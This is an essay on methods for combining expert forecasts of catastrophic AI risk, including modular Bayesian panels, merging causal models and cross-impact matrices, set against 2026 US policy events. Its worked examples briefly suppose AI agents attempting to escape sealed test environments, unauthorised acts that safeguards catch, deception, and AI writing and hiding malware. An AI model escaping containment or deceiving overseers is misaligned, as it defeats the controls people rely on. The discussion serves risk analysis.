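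The White House chose voluntary commitments. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and audits. He also signed an executive order on AI that day, but *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) explains that it changes no statute and imposes no obligations on private parties. In October a federal task force told AI developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

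In the latest step, officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The 70% in the worked example could look right or wrong depending on what counts as regulation. The government responded to the July incident in ten weeks if the accord counts, but had not responded after more than four months if only a binding law does.

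Government action can slow deployment without a new statute. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used existing powers to impose export controls on two Anthropic models over fears that users could get around their safeguards. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that both were offline worldwide for nearly three weeks, and that OpenAI limited the rollout of its own new models at the government's request. Government action was therefore already slowing deployment before the July incident. Officials acted because of a reported weakness in the safeguards, not because an AI system had pursued aims of its own.

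Some of the pressure for legislation came from outside this feedback loop. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse relays a report that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic was the main motive for one bipartisan bill. In the November elections, 56% of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Some of them were probably thinking of electricity bills, since voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres.

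The elections also changed the chance that an incident leads to a law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so four Republicans would be enough if every Democrat agreed. But 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* stresses that the president opposes binding regulation and can veto it. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so at least 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives would have to join the Democrats. A political scientist who estimated the chance of such a law in July would need to revise the estimate in January, even if nothing had changed in AI.

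Even "a federal law passes" is ambiguous. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. A later outline from one sponsor would keep stricter state laws. In a state with strict rules, the original bill could leave developers with fewer duties than before.

The events of 2026 also make it harder to date the variables. OpenAI paused and resumed training within 11 days, while Congress had passed no binding law on the matter in four months. If each period is a year, the whole pause falls within one period, and so does the feedback loop that dating was meant to remove. Weekly periods would keep cause and effect in order, but ten years of them would require about 3,100 estimates if the six numbers could change each week. Dating also doesn't separate the variables completely, because companies may slow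 down now if they expect a law later. OpenAI's pauses may have been partly for this reason, but its public statements aren't enough to determine whether they were.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A published estimate of the risk of catastrophe can change that risk. Suppose the risk is 10% if legislators pass a certain law and 30% if they don't, and they will pass it if and only if the published estimate is 20% or more. If a forecaster publishes 30%, the law passes and the risk falls to 10%. If she publishes 10%, the law doesn't pass and the risk stays at 30%. No published figure can be right, for the same reason that the three extreme rules can't all hold.

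If people respond gradually to a published forecast, the forecast can still be correct. Suppose the risk is originally 30%, and each percentage point in the published forecast leads people to remove 2% of that original risk. Publishing 30% then lowers the risk to 12%, while publishing 12% lowers it only to 22.8%. A forecast of 18.75% is correct, because people remove 37.5% of the original risk and leave 18.75%. But to find this number, a forecaster has to know how the public and legislators respond to forecasts, which alignment researchers are rarely trained to study.

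In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six, and the chance of one from unaligned AI at about one in ten. These figures assume that humanity will probably take the risks more seriously as they grow. Without that response, his estimate of the total risk would be about one in three.

Anyone who combines Ord's figure with a political forecast could easily count the response twice. If the response also halves the risk from AI, that risk would be about one in five without it. Someone who mistakes one in ten for a purely technical estimate, and halves it again because regulation seems likely, would get one in twenty. A legislator could make a more dangerous mistake by deciding that one in ten is low enough to do nothing, when the figure is that low only because Ord expected legislators to act.

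A forecaster can avoid both problems by publishing two figures, such as a 30% risk of catastrophe without the law and 10% with it. These figures stay correct however legislators react, provided that the forecast affects the risk only by changing whether the law passes. If developers also tested more because the 30% figure frightened them, the risk without the law would fall below 30%.

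## When separate panels can be combined without loss

Hidden averages, shared evidence and feedback can each spoil a combination of specialist estimates. In *A conditional independence framework for coherent modularized inference*, Leonelli, Barons and Smith (2018) ask when panels can work separately without loss.

The question of when separate panels can be combined without loss came up in planning for nuclear emergencies. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, European governments responded in conflicting ways, so several institutes built a common decision support system called RODOS. *Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems* (Smith, Barons and Leonelli, 2015) reports that its modules ended up passing only average forecasts to one another, without their uncertainty.

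An average can badly mislead the panel that receives it. Suppose an economist thinks AI capabilities are equally likely to double once or three times in the next few years, and reports the average, which is two doublings. If the risk of alignment failure is 5% after one doubling, 10% after two and 45% after three, the alignment panel will answer 10%. The correct figure is the average of 5% and 45%, which is 25%.

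Leonelli and colleagues therefore have each panel report a full probability distribution for its own variables, given whatever it needs to know about the other variables. They imagine a single reasoner, the "supraBayesian", who adopts all the reports as her own beliefs. Combining the reports loses nothing if she ends up with the same beliefs she would have formed by examining all the evidence herself.

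### The theorem

The panels first have to agree on the variables and on which variables depend on which, which Leonelli and colleagues call a structural consensus. They don't need to agree on any probabilities. In the example of 1,000 futures, they would agree that regulation affects the pace of deployment and that both affect alignment failure.

Each panel is then responsible for its own parameters, the numbers in its tables. The political scientist has one, the economist two and the machine-learning researcher four. The theorem allows alignment failure to depend heavily on regulation, but it requires uncertainty about one panel's numbers to be unrelated to uncertainty about another's. For example, if the economist's 0.2 turned out to be 0.4, that must not give anyone a reason to change the machine-learning researcher's four numbers.

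The theorem distinguishes evidence that all the panels share from evidence that each panel uses for its own parameters. It sets four conditions:

- **Delegable:** the shared evidence and the panels' own evidence together include everything relevant, so nobody is holding back information that another panel could use.
- **Separately informed:** for someone who already knows a panel's parameters, that panel's evidence gives no information about the other panels' parameters.
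- **Cutting:** once a panel has used the shared evidence and its own, the other panels' evidence gives no further information about its parameters.
- **Commonly separated:** given only the shared evidence, the panels' parameters are independent of one another.

To see why these are enough, suppose the single reasoner starts with only the shared evidence. She treats the panels' parameters as independent because they are commonly separated. She then reads the political panel's evidence. Since that panel is separately informed, she changes her view of the political parameters but not of the others. By the cutting condition, the other panels' evidence doesn't change her view of the political parameters. Delegability means that there is nothing else to read. She therefore agrees with the political panel about its parameters, and by the same reasoning with every other panel about theirs. Her joint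 distribution is the product of their reports:

P(all parameters | all evidence) = P₁(panel 1's parameters) × P₂(panel 2's parameters) × …

In a chain of conditional estimates from different panels, she can simply multiply their average figures.

Under a second theorem, the panels can keep working separately after new data arrive if and only if the likelihood (the probability of the data given the parameters) splits into one factor per panel. A single experiment can inform two panels if its likelihood splits this way.

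### Contaminated food

Leonelli and colleagues illustrate the danger with two panels that monitor food safety. One estimates how often food is poisonous, and the other how often inspectors fail to stop it. The public is exposed when a batch is poisonous and also passes inspection. An experiment with 100 batches gives these results:

| | Stopped | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5 | 45 | 50 |
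| Poisonous | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

(The paper describes the second variable as showing whether inspectors detect contamination. Its calculation of exposure works only if a 1 means that they don't, so the table uses that reading.)

Each panel sees only its own totals. The first concludes that 50% of batches are poisonous, and the second that 50% pass inspection. Multiplying the two gives a 25% chance of exposure. But the whole table shows only five poisonous batches that passed, so the chance is about 5%.

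The panels agreed that whether a batch is poisonous has no bearing on whether inspectors stop it. The table contradicts this, since inspectors pass 90% of safe batches but only 10% of poisonous ones. Someone who insisted on the agreed structure would still answer 25% after seeing the whole table, because only the totals matter under that structure. The theorem guarantees that panels do as well as a single person who shares their assumptions, but who may also be wrong.

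Asking the second panel what share of poisonous batches pass inspection would have avoided the error. The panel would have answered 10%, and 50% × 10% gives the correct 5%. But to answer, it would need records showing which inspected batches were poisonous.

### Testing the conditions on AI

Leonelli and colleagues do not discuss AI, so the applications and figures below are new and not theirs.

The fields concerned with AI have at best a partial structural consensus. Even some reviewers of Carlsmith's report wanted to change his list of premises, and political scientists and economists would probably propose further changes. This problem seems manageable, since people can negotiate a list of variables without agreeing on any of the numbers.

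Incidents are harder to handle because one incident can inform several panels. Suppose a company runs an AI agent 100 times in a sealed environment and reports five escapes. An escape occurs only if the agent attempts one and containment fails. The alignment panel thinks the agent attempts an escape in either 10% or 50% of runs, and the security panel thinks containment fails in either 10% or 50% of attempts. Each panel considers its two values equally likely, so both averages are 30%, and multiplying these gives an escape rate of 9%.

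The five escapes fit well with one rate being 10% and the other 50%, but they don't show which is which. Each panel therefore keeps an average of about 30%, and the product of their estimates remains about 9%, even though everyone has seen an escape rate of 5%. The escape data has linked the two panels' parameters, because evidence that containment is good is now evidence that the agent often tries to escape.

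The company could prevent this by also reporting failed attempts. If the agent tried to escape in 50 of 100 runs and succeeded in five, the alignment panel can estimate how often it tries (50 out of 100), and the security panel can estimate how often an attempt succeeds (five out of 50). The likelihood then splits into one factor for each panel, and multiplying the two rates gives the overall escape rate of 5%. Rules that require companies to report failed attempts would make it easier for specialists to work separately.

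Panels can violate the condition of being separately informed when only one of them has seen a piece of evidence, as in the earlier example where only the political scientist knew about a serious incident. Sharing the evidence fixes this. Leonelli and colleagues say that delegability holds if panels collaborate instead of competing, but employees of rival AI companies may not be free to share what they know.

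The cutting condition fails if a panel interprets its evidence by averaging over a parameter from another field. For example, a low number of reported incidents could mean that AI systems behave well or that companies report incidents poorly. An alignment panel that relies on its own guess about reporting will need to change its estimate if specialists in corporate behaviour later find that reporting is poor.

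Common separation is perhaps the least plausible of the four conditions for AI, because the competence of institutions affects so many of the subquestions. Suppose institutions are equally likely to be competent or incompetent. If they are competent, strict regulation has an 80% chance of passing and alignment has a 10% chance of failing. If they are incompetent, the chances are 20% and 50%. The political panel therefore reports an average of 50% and the alignment panel 30%. Multiplying these averages suggests a 15% chance that regulation passes and alignment still fails. The correct figure is the average of 0.8 × 0.1 and 0.2 × 0.5, or 9%.

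As with Carlsmith's premises, the panels can correct this by making the shared factor a separate variable, but only if someone has thought of it.

Panels could also restrict the evidence they use. Leonelli and colleagues recommend an admissibility protocol, a set of rules about which evidence counts, and compare it to the rules that Cochrane reviews use to select medical studies. A protocol for AI might exclude counts of escapes that don't also report the number of attempts. This would keep the panels separate, but it would discard some of the little direct evidence there is.

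When the conditions fail, Leonelli and colleagues suggest approximate methods that keep the panels separate. Their preliminary results are encouraging, provided that statisticians keep checking whether the agreed structure still fits the data, but there is little data on AI catastrophe to check it against. The conditions are less strict if the panels' estimates are used only to choose between policies, so a legislator may be able to use separate panels even when a forecaster can't.

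### Voting on causes and effects

Panels that begin with different views of what causes what need some way to reach a structural consensus. Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, show that voting may not work. In their example, three experts advise an aid agency about famine:

- The first thinks that crop yields affect famine, and famine affects political conflict.
- The second thinks that famine affects political conflict, and political conflict affects crop yields.
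- The third thinks that political conflict affects crop yields, and crop yields affect famine.

Two of the three experts support each link, so a majority vote accepts all of them. The accepted links form a loop from yields to famine to conflict and back to yields, which no expert believes in.

The same problem affects methods other than majority voting. Bradley and colleagues set four requirements for a method of merging causal judgments. It should accept any combination of loop-free opinions, and its result should be free of loops. Whether it includes a link should depend only on the experts' opinions about that link, with no bias for or against including it. No single expert should always determine the entire result. With three or more variables, no method meets all four requirements.

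Letting a specialist decide each link doesn't help. The three specialists in the previous section each had a loop-free view of one link, but their views together formed a loop.

Bradley and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid loops. If the experts agree on the order of events in time, and accept that causes come before effects, no vote can produce a loop. This is another reason to put dates on the variables. The experts could instead require a large majority for each link. With m variables, the share in favour must exceed (m − 1)/m, which is two thirds for three variables and 90% for ten. Such a rule may leave hardly any links.

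Voting link by link can also hide agreement. Suppose all the specialists think that competition between AI companies raises the risk of catastrophe. One thinks it does so by shortening tests, another by weakening security, and a third by encouraging secrecy. No single link gets a majority, so the merged diagram shows no effect of competition. The experts could settle the links one at a time, rejecting any that would complete a loop, but then whoever sets the order can influence the result.

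Bradley and colleagues favour agreeing on the causal diagram before combining any probabilities. One of their reasons is that averaging estimates can link two subquestions that every specialist considers independent, as shown in the section on multiplying and averaging.

### Merging only compatible models

Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020), in *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, avoid the impossibility result by merging only models that are compatible. Their models contain equations as well as arrows, so each model determines the value of a variable from the values of its causes. Two models are fully compatible if, for every variable they share, one of them is at least as informative as the other. In its strictest form, this requires three things:

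- The variable's direct causes in the simpler model are its nearest shared causes in the more detailed one.
- Every outside influence on the variable passes through those causes.
- Both models give the variable the same value whenever the other shared variables have the same values.

The merged model then takes the equation for each variable from the more informative model. For example, a political scientist may draw an arrow directly from regulation to alignment failure, while an engineer's model has regulation increasing testing, which reduces failures. If they agree on the overall effect and the other requirements hold, the merged model uses the engineer's version. Alrajeh and colleagues prove that merging compatible models never creates a loop and preserves the conclusions of both.

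When two models contain the same variables, this method keeps a link only if both models have it. This bias against links violates one of Bradley, Dietrich and List's requirements. Alrajeh and colleagues consider that requirement unreasonable. Their objection seems fair, though they also give up the ability to merge every set of opinions.

Some of the famine experts' models are incompatible. One expert says that political conflict affects famine only through crop yields, while another says it also has a direct effect. A policymaker who can't merge such models can still assign probabilities to them. In one example, she has 40% confidence in the first expert, 60% in the second, and 50% in a third who agrees with the second but adds government corruption as a cause of conflict. If she treats the experts' chances of being right as independent and rules out combinations of experts who contradict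 one another, the three models get probabilities of 14%, 32% and 54%. Independence is doubtful for experts who learned from the same literature.

### When each specialist leaves out what the other studies

A missing link in an expert's causal model can mean that she looked for an effect and found none, or that she never looked. Friedenberg and Halpern (2018) use this difference in *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas*. Their example is a chemical reaction between substances A and B. One expert studies the reaction and knows that it needs at least 9 units of A and B combined when freezing, 5 when cool and 4 when hot. She ignores any effect of temperature on the amount of B. The other expert studies how B forms and knows that freezing adds 2 units of it. He assumes that the reaction always needs 5 units.

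Under the stricter rules of Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern, these models are incompatible because only the first has an arrow from temperature to the reaction. But the second expert never considered that arrow. Friedenberg and Halpern say that one model "can explain" another with respect to a variable if three conditions hold. The two models must allow the same values for the variable. The first expert must have considered every influence on it that the second considered. And for every result in the second model, some background circumstances in the first must produce the same result.

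The first expert's model can explain the second's with respect to the reaction, because it also requires 5 units for a reaction at a cool temperature. The second expert's model can explain the first's with respect to the amount of B. The merged model therefore takes the reaction rule from the first expert and the rule for B from the second. Suppose there are 3 units of A and, without freezing, there would be 3 units of B. Freezing raises B to 5, for a combined amount of 8. The second expert would expect a reaction, but the merged model correctly applies the threshold of 9 and predicts none.

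The single assumption that the second expert was thinking of cool conditions explains his whole view of the reaction. Friedenberg and Halpern advise less confidence in a merger that needs different background circumstances to explain each result. This would be a useful safeguard in AI forecasting, where almost any disagreement is easy to explain away with something vague, such as the quality of institutions.

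The chemists' omissions do no harm because they concern different variables. Omissions are more harmful when two specialists study different causes of the same variable. Alrajeh and colleagues give an example about radicalisation in American prisons. One expert, who studied a Pennsylvania prison, attributes disorder to corrupt staff, lax management and prisoners' freedom to move around. The other, who studied Texas prisons, attributes it to rapid growth in the number of inmates, inmates' role in keeping order, and deprivation. Neither considered everything the other did, so neither model can explain the other with respect to disorder.

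Alrajeh and colleagues define a weaker, partial form of compatibility for such cases. The merged model includes all six causes of disorder, and its equation covers changes in one expert's causes while the other's stay at their usual values. If causes from both lists change together, the result may be undefined, because neither expert has specified what happens then.

Alignment failure is very likely to have this problem. Suppose an engineer finds that a new training method lowers the failure rate from 20% to 5% at companies that nobody inspects, and a political scientist finds that inspections lower it from 20% to 10% at companies that use the old method. If inspections also halve the rate at companies that use the new method, it falls to 2.5%. If they catch only problems that the new method already prevents, it stays at 5%. If they lead developers to train on the inspectors' test, as in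 the earlier example about deception, it could be higher than 5%. Both specialists can be right about their own findings without knowing which of these is true, but a forecast for an inspected industry that uses the new method needs the failure rate with both measures in place.

Merging can produce absurd results even when it leaves no gaps. In another example from Friedenberg and Halpern, one expert's model makes an outcome occur only when exactly one of two causes is present. In the second expert's model, a common factor controls both causes, so they are always present or absent together. The outcome never occurs in the merged model, although the second expert had left it open. Similarly, suppose an engineer thinks alignment failures happen only when companies deploy powerful systems without thorough testing, and an economist thinks well-funded companies both deploy such systems and test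 them thoroughly, while other companies do neither. Merging their models would make alignment failure impossible. Friedenberg and Halpern treat such models as incompatible and call for more experiments.

They also stress that a decision-maker has to think about why experts disagree before merging their models. Someone combining the estimates could begin by asking specialists which influences they have examined, as well as which ones they believe in. That would take little time and would show which influences two fields have both left unexamined.

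### Weak links and short periods

Dividing a causal model between experts is most useful when the parts have few connections. Alrajeh and colleagues use the example of the British inquiries that followed the death of a child, Peter Connelly, in 2007. Each expert covered only one area, such as social services, the police, medicine or the courts. Alrajeh and colleagues had to split social services in two to divide part of the model without creating a loop, because a visit by social workers influenced whether there was a court hearing, which then influenced whether the child went on a protection register. A model of AI policy might similarly have to separate what legislators do before an incident from what they do after it.

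The social scientist Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called a system nearly decomposable if its parts have strong internal connections but only weak connections to one another. His two main propositions about such systems, quoted in the blog post *Complex systems* (2011), are that each part behaves approximately independently of the others in the short run and depends on them "in only an aggregate way" in the long run.

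*The Architecture of Complexity* gives the example of an insulated building whose rooms contain cubicles. Heat moves quickly between cubicles in the same room and slowly between rooms. Suppose two rooms start 8 degrees apart and the difference shrinks by 1% an hour. After an hour it is still 7.9 degrees, so someone studying one room over that hour can ignore the other. After 200 hours it is about 1 degree, so someone forecasting one room's temperature that far ahead needs to know the other room's average temperature, but not the temperature of each cubicle.

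A weak link between politics and AI risk would work in much the same way. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe is 2% without regulation and 1% with it. At the start of each year, regulation has a 10% chance of passing, and it then stays in force. An alignment researcher who ignores politics will put the risk for the coming year at 2%, when it is 1.9%. Over twenty years, she will put the risk at 33% instead of 24%.

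Separate panels can probably study some AI subquestions over short periods. One is whether a training method reduces deception in current models, since the result of a few weeks' experiment hardly depends on Congress. The supply of advanced chips over the next year may be another, because new factories take longer than that to build. The pace of deployment is a poor candidate, because export controls and companies' pauses slowed it in 2026 even though Congress passed no binding law. A one-year forecast of deployment might therefore ignore new legislation, but not companies' own reactions or the use of existing powers.

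Another blog post, *Simon on complexity* (2013), points out that non-linearity is a problem for near-decomposability, because it means a small disturbance in one part can have large consequences in another. For example, a single serious incident could suddenly turn a weak link between alignment and politics into a strong one.

Estimates of catastrophe usually cover decades, so they depend more on Simon's proposition about the long run. If politics affects alignment only through a few totals, such as the amount of computing power in use and the months of testing before each release, political scientists could forecast those totals and alignment researchers could take them as given. Each total would be an interface variable, a quantity defined in advance that one panel estimates and the next conditions its own estimate on. The particle count plays the same role on List's pollution committee.

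However, the choice of total matters. Suppose nine developers test their systems for twelve months and a tenth doesn't test at all. One untested system may be enough to cause a catastrophe, so an alignment researcher would learn more from the shortest testing time (zero) than from the average (nearly eleven months).

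## Methods for eliciting linked estimates

### Panels on a reactor accident

Nuclear engineers had panels working with interface variables long before anyone modelled AI risk. In 1990 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published NUREG-1150, a study of severe accident risks at five power plants. Review committees had criticised the earlier Reactor Safety Study and a draft of NUREG-1150. According to *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150*, the researchers responded by developing a formal procedure for expert judgment.

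Separate panels covered successive stages of a core-melt accident. One studied events inside the reactor vessel. Another estimated the pressures that burning hydrogen or a burst vessel would put on the containment building, and structural engineers estimated the pressure at which the building would fail. Two more panels studied how a molten core breaks down concrete and how much radioactive material escapes.

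Pressure is a nearly ideal interface variable. An appendix by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission compares the loads on one plant's containment with the pressures its structures can bear. In an invented example, the load is equally likely to be 60 or 100 pounds per square inch, and the building is equally likely to fail at 80 or 120. It fails only if the load is 100 and the strength is 80, which has a probability of 25%. The structural engineers can estimate the strength without knowing how hydrogen burns, and the people who estimate the load don't need to know how concrete cracks. Even so, the engineers answered separate questions about detonations at two plants, presumably because a single steady pressure doesn't describe a blast.

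Other links between stages took the form of defined cases. Harper, Breeding and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks* (1990), record the answers of the panel on the reactor vessel. One question was whether heat would burst a large pipe before the vessel itself gave way, which would relieve the pressure inside. The project staff described three situations:

- The steam generators are dry, nothing leaks, and the pressure is 2,500 pounds per square inch.
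- The pump seals leak early, so the pressure drops to as little as 1,200 but may recover.
- The pump seals leak, but emergency cooling water still flows and the pressure stays near 1,200.

Each probability applied only if its situation arose, so the experts didn't have to say how likely the situation was. They gave no figures for the third situation because they thought the pipe was extremely unlikely to burst. The experts had a half-day of training and two or three months to prepare. A specialist in probability and an analyst who knew the risk model then interviewed each of them for about two hours. Most of the experts did a practice quiz and found that they were overconfident. This process takes a lot of expert time, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission used the project's own staff as the panel for some other important questions.

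The handover didn't always work, because some experts divided a question into cases of their own. The staff asked the experts to settle the differences. Where differences remained, the staff kept the cases that everyone had used and the most important of the rest. If an expert had no answer for one of these, the staff used that expert's answer for the closest case or the average of the other experts' answers. Harper and colleagues acknowledge that using the average understates the uncertainty.

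They also found that for many questions the differences between cases were insignificant compared with the differences between experts. This could mean that the conditions hardly mattered, but it can also happen when experts agree that a condition matters. Suppose three experts answer 10%, 40% and 70% in one case and 20%, 50% and 80% in another. Their answers differ by up to 60 points within each case, but all three give an answer 10 points higher in the second case. The staff used such comparisons to decide which cases to merge, and merging cases removes a link between stages even if the link is real.

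Averaging can create a link that no specialist believes in, as an earlier section showed, and it can also nearly erase a link that a specialist has worked out. Of the three experts who answered the question about the pipe, only one made his answer depend on how much hydrogen the accident had produced, which was the subject of another question. His answers had a correlation of 0.43 with the hydrogen results. After the staff combined all three experts' answers with equal weight, the correlation was 0.06. Giving his answers a third of the weight would by itself reduce the correlation to about 0.14. The rest of the fall comes from the other two experts, whose answers were mostly all or nothing and had no connection with hydrogen.

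### Nine panels on British food

*A decision support system for addressing food security in the UK* (Barons, Fonseca and colleagues, 2020) applies the combination theorem from the previous section to a question that, like AI risk, involves economics and politics. The system is meant to help local councils compare policies on household hunger. Its diagram divides 16 variables among nine panels. A weather panel informs a food supply panel, which informs a panel on food prices. An economy panel informs the panels on oil, income and the cost of living. Each panel gives its expectations under every policy the council is considering.

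Barons and colleagues give some practical rules for passing estimates between panels. Each panel's output has to match the input the next panel needs, and if it doesn't, somebody may have to build a small model to convert it. If the experts strongly disagree about whether a link exists, the first version of the diagram should include it, unless they agree that its effect is weak. If two panels would each forecast the same variable, it should get its own panel. For example, floods can disrupt both the growing and the distribution of food. Two panels that made their own flood forecasts could contradict each other, so both should use a flood specialist's forecast.

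The published version uses statistical models fitted to eleven years of public data in place of panels, none of which have met. The system scores each policy by the malnutrition and educational disadvantage it predicts, with lower scores being better. Doing nothing scores 0.240, a 25% rise in food prices scores 0.281, and a 25% fall scores 0.209.

Two details in the paper show how easily a handover between panels can fail. The weather panel delivers the number of frosty days, but none of the other panels' equations uses it. And a policy that cuts "the output of food production" by 25% scores 0.216, which is better than doing nothing, although less food should not reduce hunger. The paper adds that this variable is "related to prices", so it may be a price index rather than a quantity, which would explain the result. A real panel that received a variable with this name would have had to guess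 which was meant.

### A handover list for AI

Neither project deals with AI, but the list below draws on their rules to sketch what a handover list for AI catastrophe might contain.

| Panel | What it delivers for each year | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Computing power of the largest training run | Capabilities |
| Capabilities | Longest task that the best systems complete reliably | Deployment, alignment |
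| Politics | Whether an inspector can block a release | Deployment, alignment |
| Deployment | Shortest period of testing before any major release | Alignment |
| Alignment | Serious unauthorised acts per million hours of use | Security, reporting |
| Security | Share of those acts that safeguards stop | Damage |
| Reporting | Share of those acts that the public hears about | Politics, in the following year |

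Reporting, like floods, has its own panel because two other panels need its estimate of how many incidents companies conceal. The alignment panel uses it to interpret past incidents, and the politics panel uses it to forecast legislation. The last row feeds into the next year, so the list has no loop within a year.

The number of cases seems manageable. If the alignment panel distinguishes three levels of capability, three lengths of testing and two kinds of law, it has 18 cases to estimate. The reactor panel gave distributions for ten cases when it estimated hydrogen production in one type of reactor.

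It is harder to make sure that the list includes everything one field needs from another. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives the example of AI causing mass unemployment, which then causes political instability. That would require a labour panel that reports to the politics panel, and probably further panels after that. The variables are also easier to manipulate than steam pressure, because a company that knows its testing time counts can leave a finished model idle for six months.

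### Asking how each event changes the others

Cross-impact analysis doesn't require ordering the subquestions. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised it in 1966 for a board game about the future, in which one event could make others more or less likely. Gordon and Hayward (1968) turned it into a computer method in *Initial Experiments with the Cross Impact Matrix Method of Forecasting*.

The experts list some events and give each a probability. For every pair, they then judge how much each event would raise or lower the other's probability if it happened. Ten events require 10 probabilities and 90 judgments about effects, compared with 1,023 numbers for a full joint distribution. A computer picks an event at random, uses its current probability to draw whether it happens, adjusts the probabilities of the remaining events, and repeats this until it has decided them all. After many runs, the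 share of runs in which an event happened is its revised probability.

If one event makes another more likely, the original formula raises the second event's probability from p to p + s × p × (1 − p), where s combines the strength of the effect with the share of the period that remains. Suppose a serious AI incident has a 50% chance, strict regulation has a 30% chance, and regulation has no effect on incidents. If s is 0.8, an incident raises the chance of regulation to 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 46.8%. Regulation then passes in 0.5 × 46.8% + 0.5 × 30% = 38.4% of runs that settle the incident first, and in 30% of runs that settle regulation first. The method reports the average, 34.2%.

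This figure is hard to interpret. The answer should still be 30% if the expert had already allowed for a possible incident, but 38.4% if the expert had assumed there would be none. The formula also limits how much one event can raise the probability of another. A 10% chance can rise to 19% at most, even if the experts think an incident would make regulation certain.

Later versions avoid these problems by asking directly for conditional probabilities, which must obey the rules of probability. If an incident has a 50% chance, regulation a 30% chance, and regulation given an incident a 46.8% chance, then regulation given no incident must have a 13.2% chance. An expert who said 70% instead of 46.8% would contradict himself, because an incident and regulation would then both happen in 35% of futures, while regulation overall would happen in only 30%.

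The two halves of the matrix also have to agree. In this example, the probability of an incident given regulation is 0.5 × 0.468 / 0.3, or 78%, so learning that regulation has passed should raise the probability of an incident from 50% to 78%. A political scientist who fills in that box by asking what effect regulation has will probably write that it makes incidents less likely. Both answers are reasonable, but they answer different questions, and the matrix has room for only one number. Putting dates on the events would help, because regulation could then follow one incident and prevent the next.

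One successor, SMIC 74, which Duperrin and Godet described in 1975, works on the assumption that experts will contradict themselves. The experts estimate the probability of each event, and its probability given that each of the other events does or doesn't happen. A computer then searches for the joint distribution closest to their answers. Six events have 64 possible combinations, which was a lot of computation at the time.

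Even a consistent matrix doesn't show how two events together affect a third. Suppose three events each have a 50% chance, and each pair is independent, so that any two happen together in 25% of futures. All three could then happen together in anywhere from 0% to 25% of futures. If the three are fully independent, the figure is 12.5%. This matters for AI because some of the most important effects depend on combinations of events, such as the law and the safety test in the earlier example about deception.

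### Putting everything in one model

Before a joint model can be built, somebody has to draw the whole diagram. Barrett and Baum's fault tree from 2016 was an early attempt, which they called version 1.0 because they expected others to develop it. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project went much further. Its summary report (Clarke, Cottier and colleagues, 2022) maps the main disagreements about catastrophic risks from AI and how they depend on one another. It covers the routes to human-level AI, how suddenly capabilities might grow, whether AI systems develop aims of their own, what safety research could achieve, and how humans might lose control. The project built software that could accept probabilities, but the report mainly describes the model's structure and leaves most of the elicitation for later.

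Recent quantitative models include numbers but are narrower in scope. Jackson and colleagues describe the method of Murray and colleagues (2025), which divides a risk into how often somebody tries to cause harm, the chance that each step of the attempt succeeds, and the damage. The modellers first estimate the risk without AI from historical data. Experts then judge how much AI changes each part, given how well AI systems score on relevant tests. In an invented example, 100 attacks a year, each with a 2% chance of success and causing $5 million of damage if it succeeds, give an expected $10 million of damage a year. If AI raises the number of attacks to 150 and the chance of success to 3%, the expected damage rises to $22.5 million. The experts give ranges instead of single figures, and a computer draws from the ranges thousands of times to estimate the uncertainty in the total.

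A companion paper applies the method to cyberattacks, for which there are at least records of past attacks and tests of hacking skill. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), by a separate team that Krystal Jackson also leads, proposes a Bayesian network for cyber threats. The network combines the variables that determine whether the threat crosses a threshold at which a government or company should respond, for example by pausing deployment. It includes defences as well as attacks but doesn't follow attacks individually.

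A risk model with five parameters has ten pairwise correlations, and one with ten parameters has forty-five. (With n parameters the number is n(n − 1)/2.) In a workshop paper that draws on a meeting of 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume the parameters are independent. They say this assumption is rarely justified, because AI capabilities tend to improve together. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it.

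Assuming independence can have a large effect on the estimate. Suppose an attack has five steps, and an AI system's success rate at each step is equally likely to be 80% or 20%, for an average of 50%. If the modellers treat the five success rates as independent, the attack's chance of success is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. But if the system is either good at all five steps or bad at all five, the chance is the average of 0.8⁵ and 0.2⁵, or about 16%. Drawing from the ranges a million times wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the computer would draw each step's success rate separately every time.

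Jackson and colleagues point out that estimating the correlations can add parameters so uncertain that they defeat the purpose. They treat this as an argument for small models. That seems right for a model of one cyberattack, but a model of AI catastrophe has to include politics, even if that makes it larger.

Standard Bayesian networks also can't contain loops. Giving each variable a date, as in the section on feedback, avoids the loops but adds many more parameters. Most models therefore show one likely method of attack against one assumed defence at a single point in time, although real attackers and defenders adapt to each other within hours. The workshop paper mentions two alternatives, updating simple models often or simulating the individual attackers and defenders, but some participants doubted that the field has the resources to keep up.

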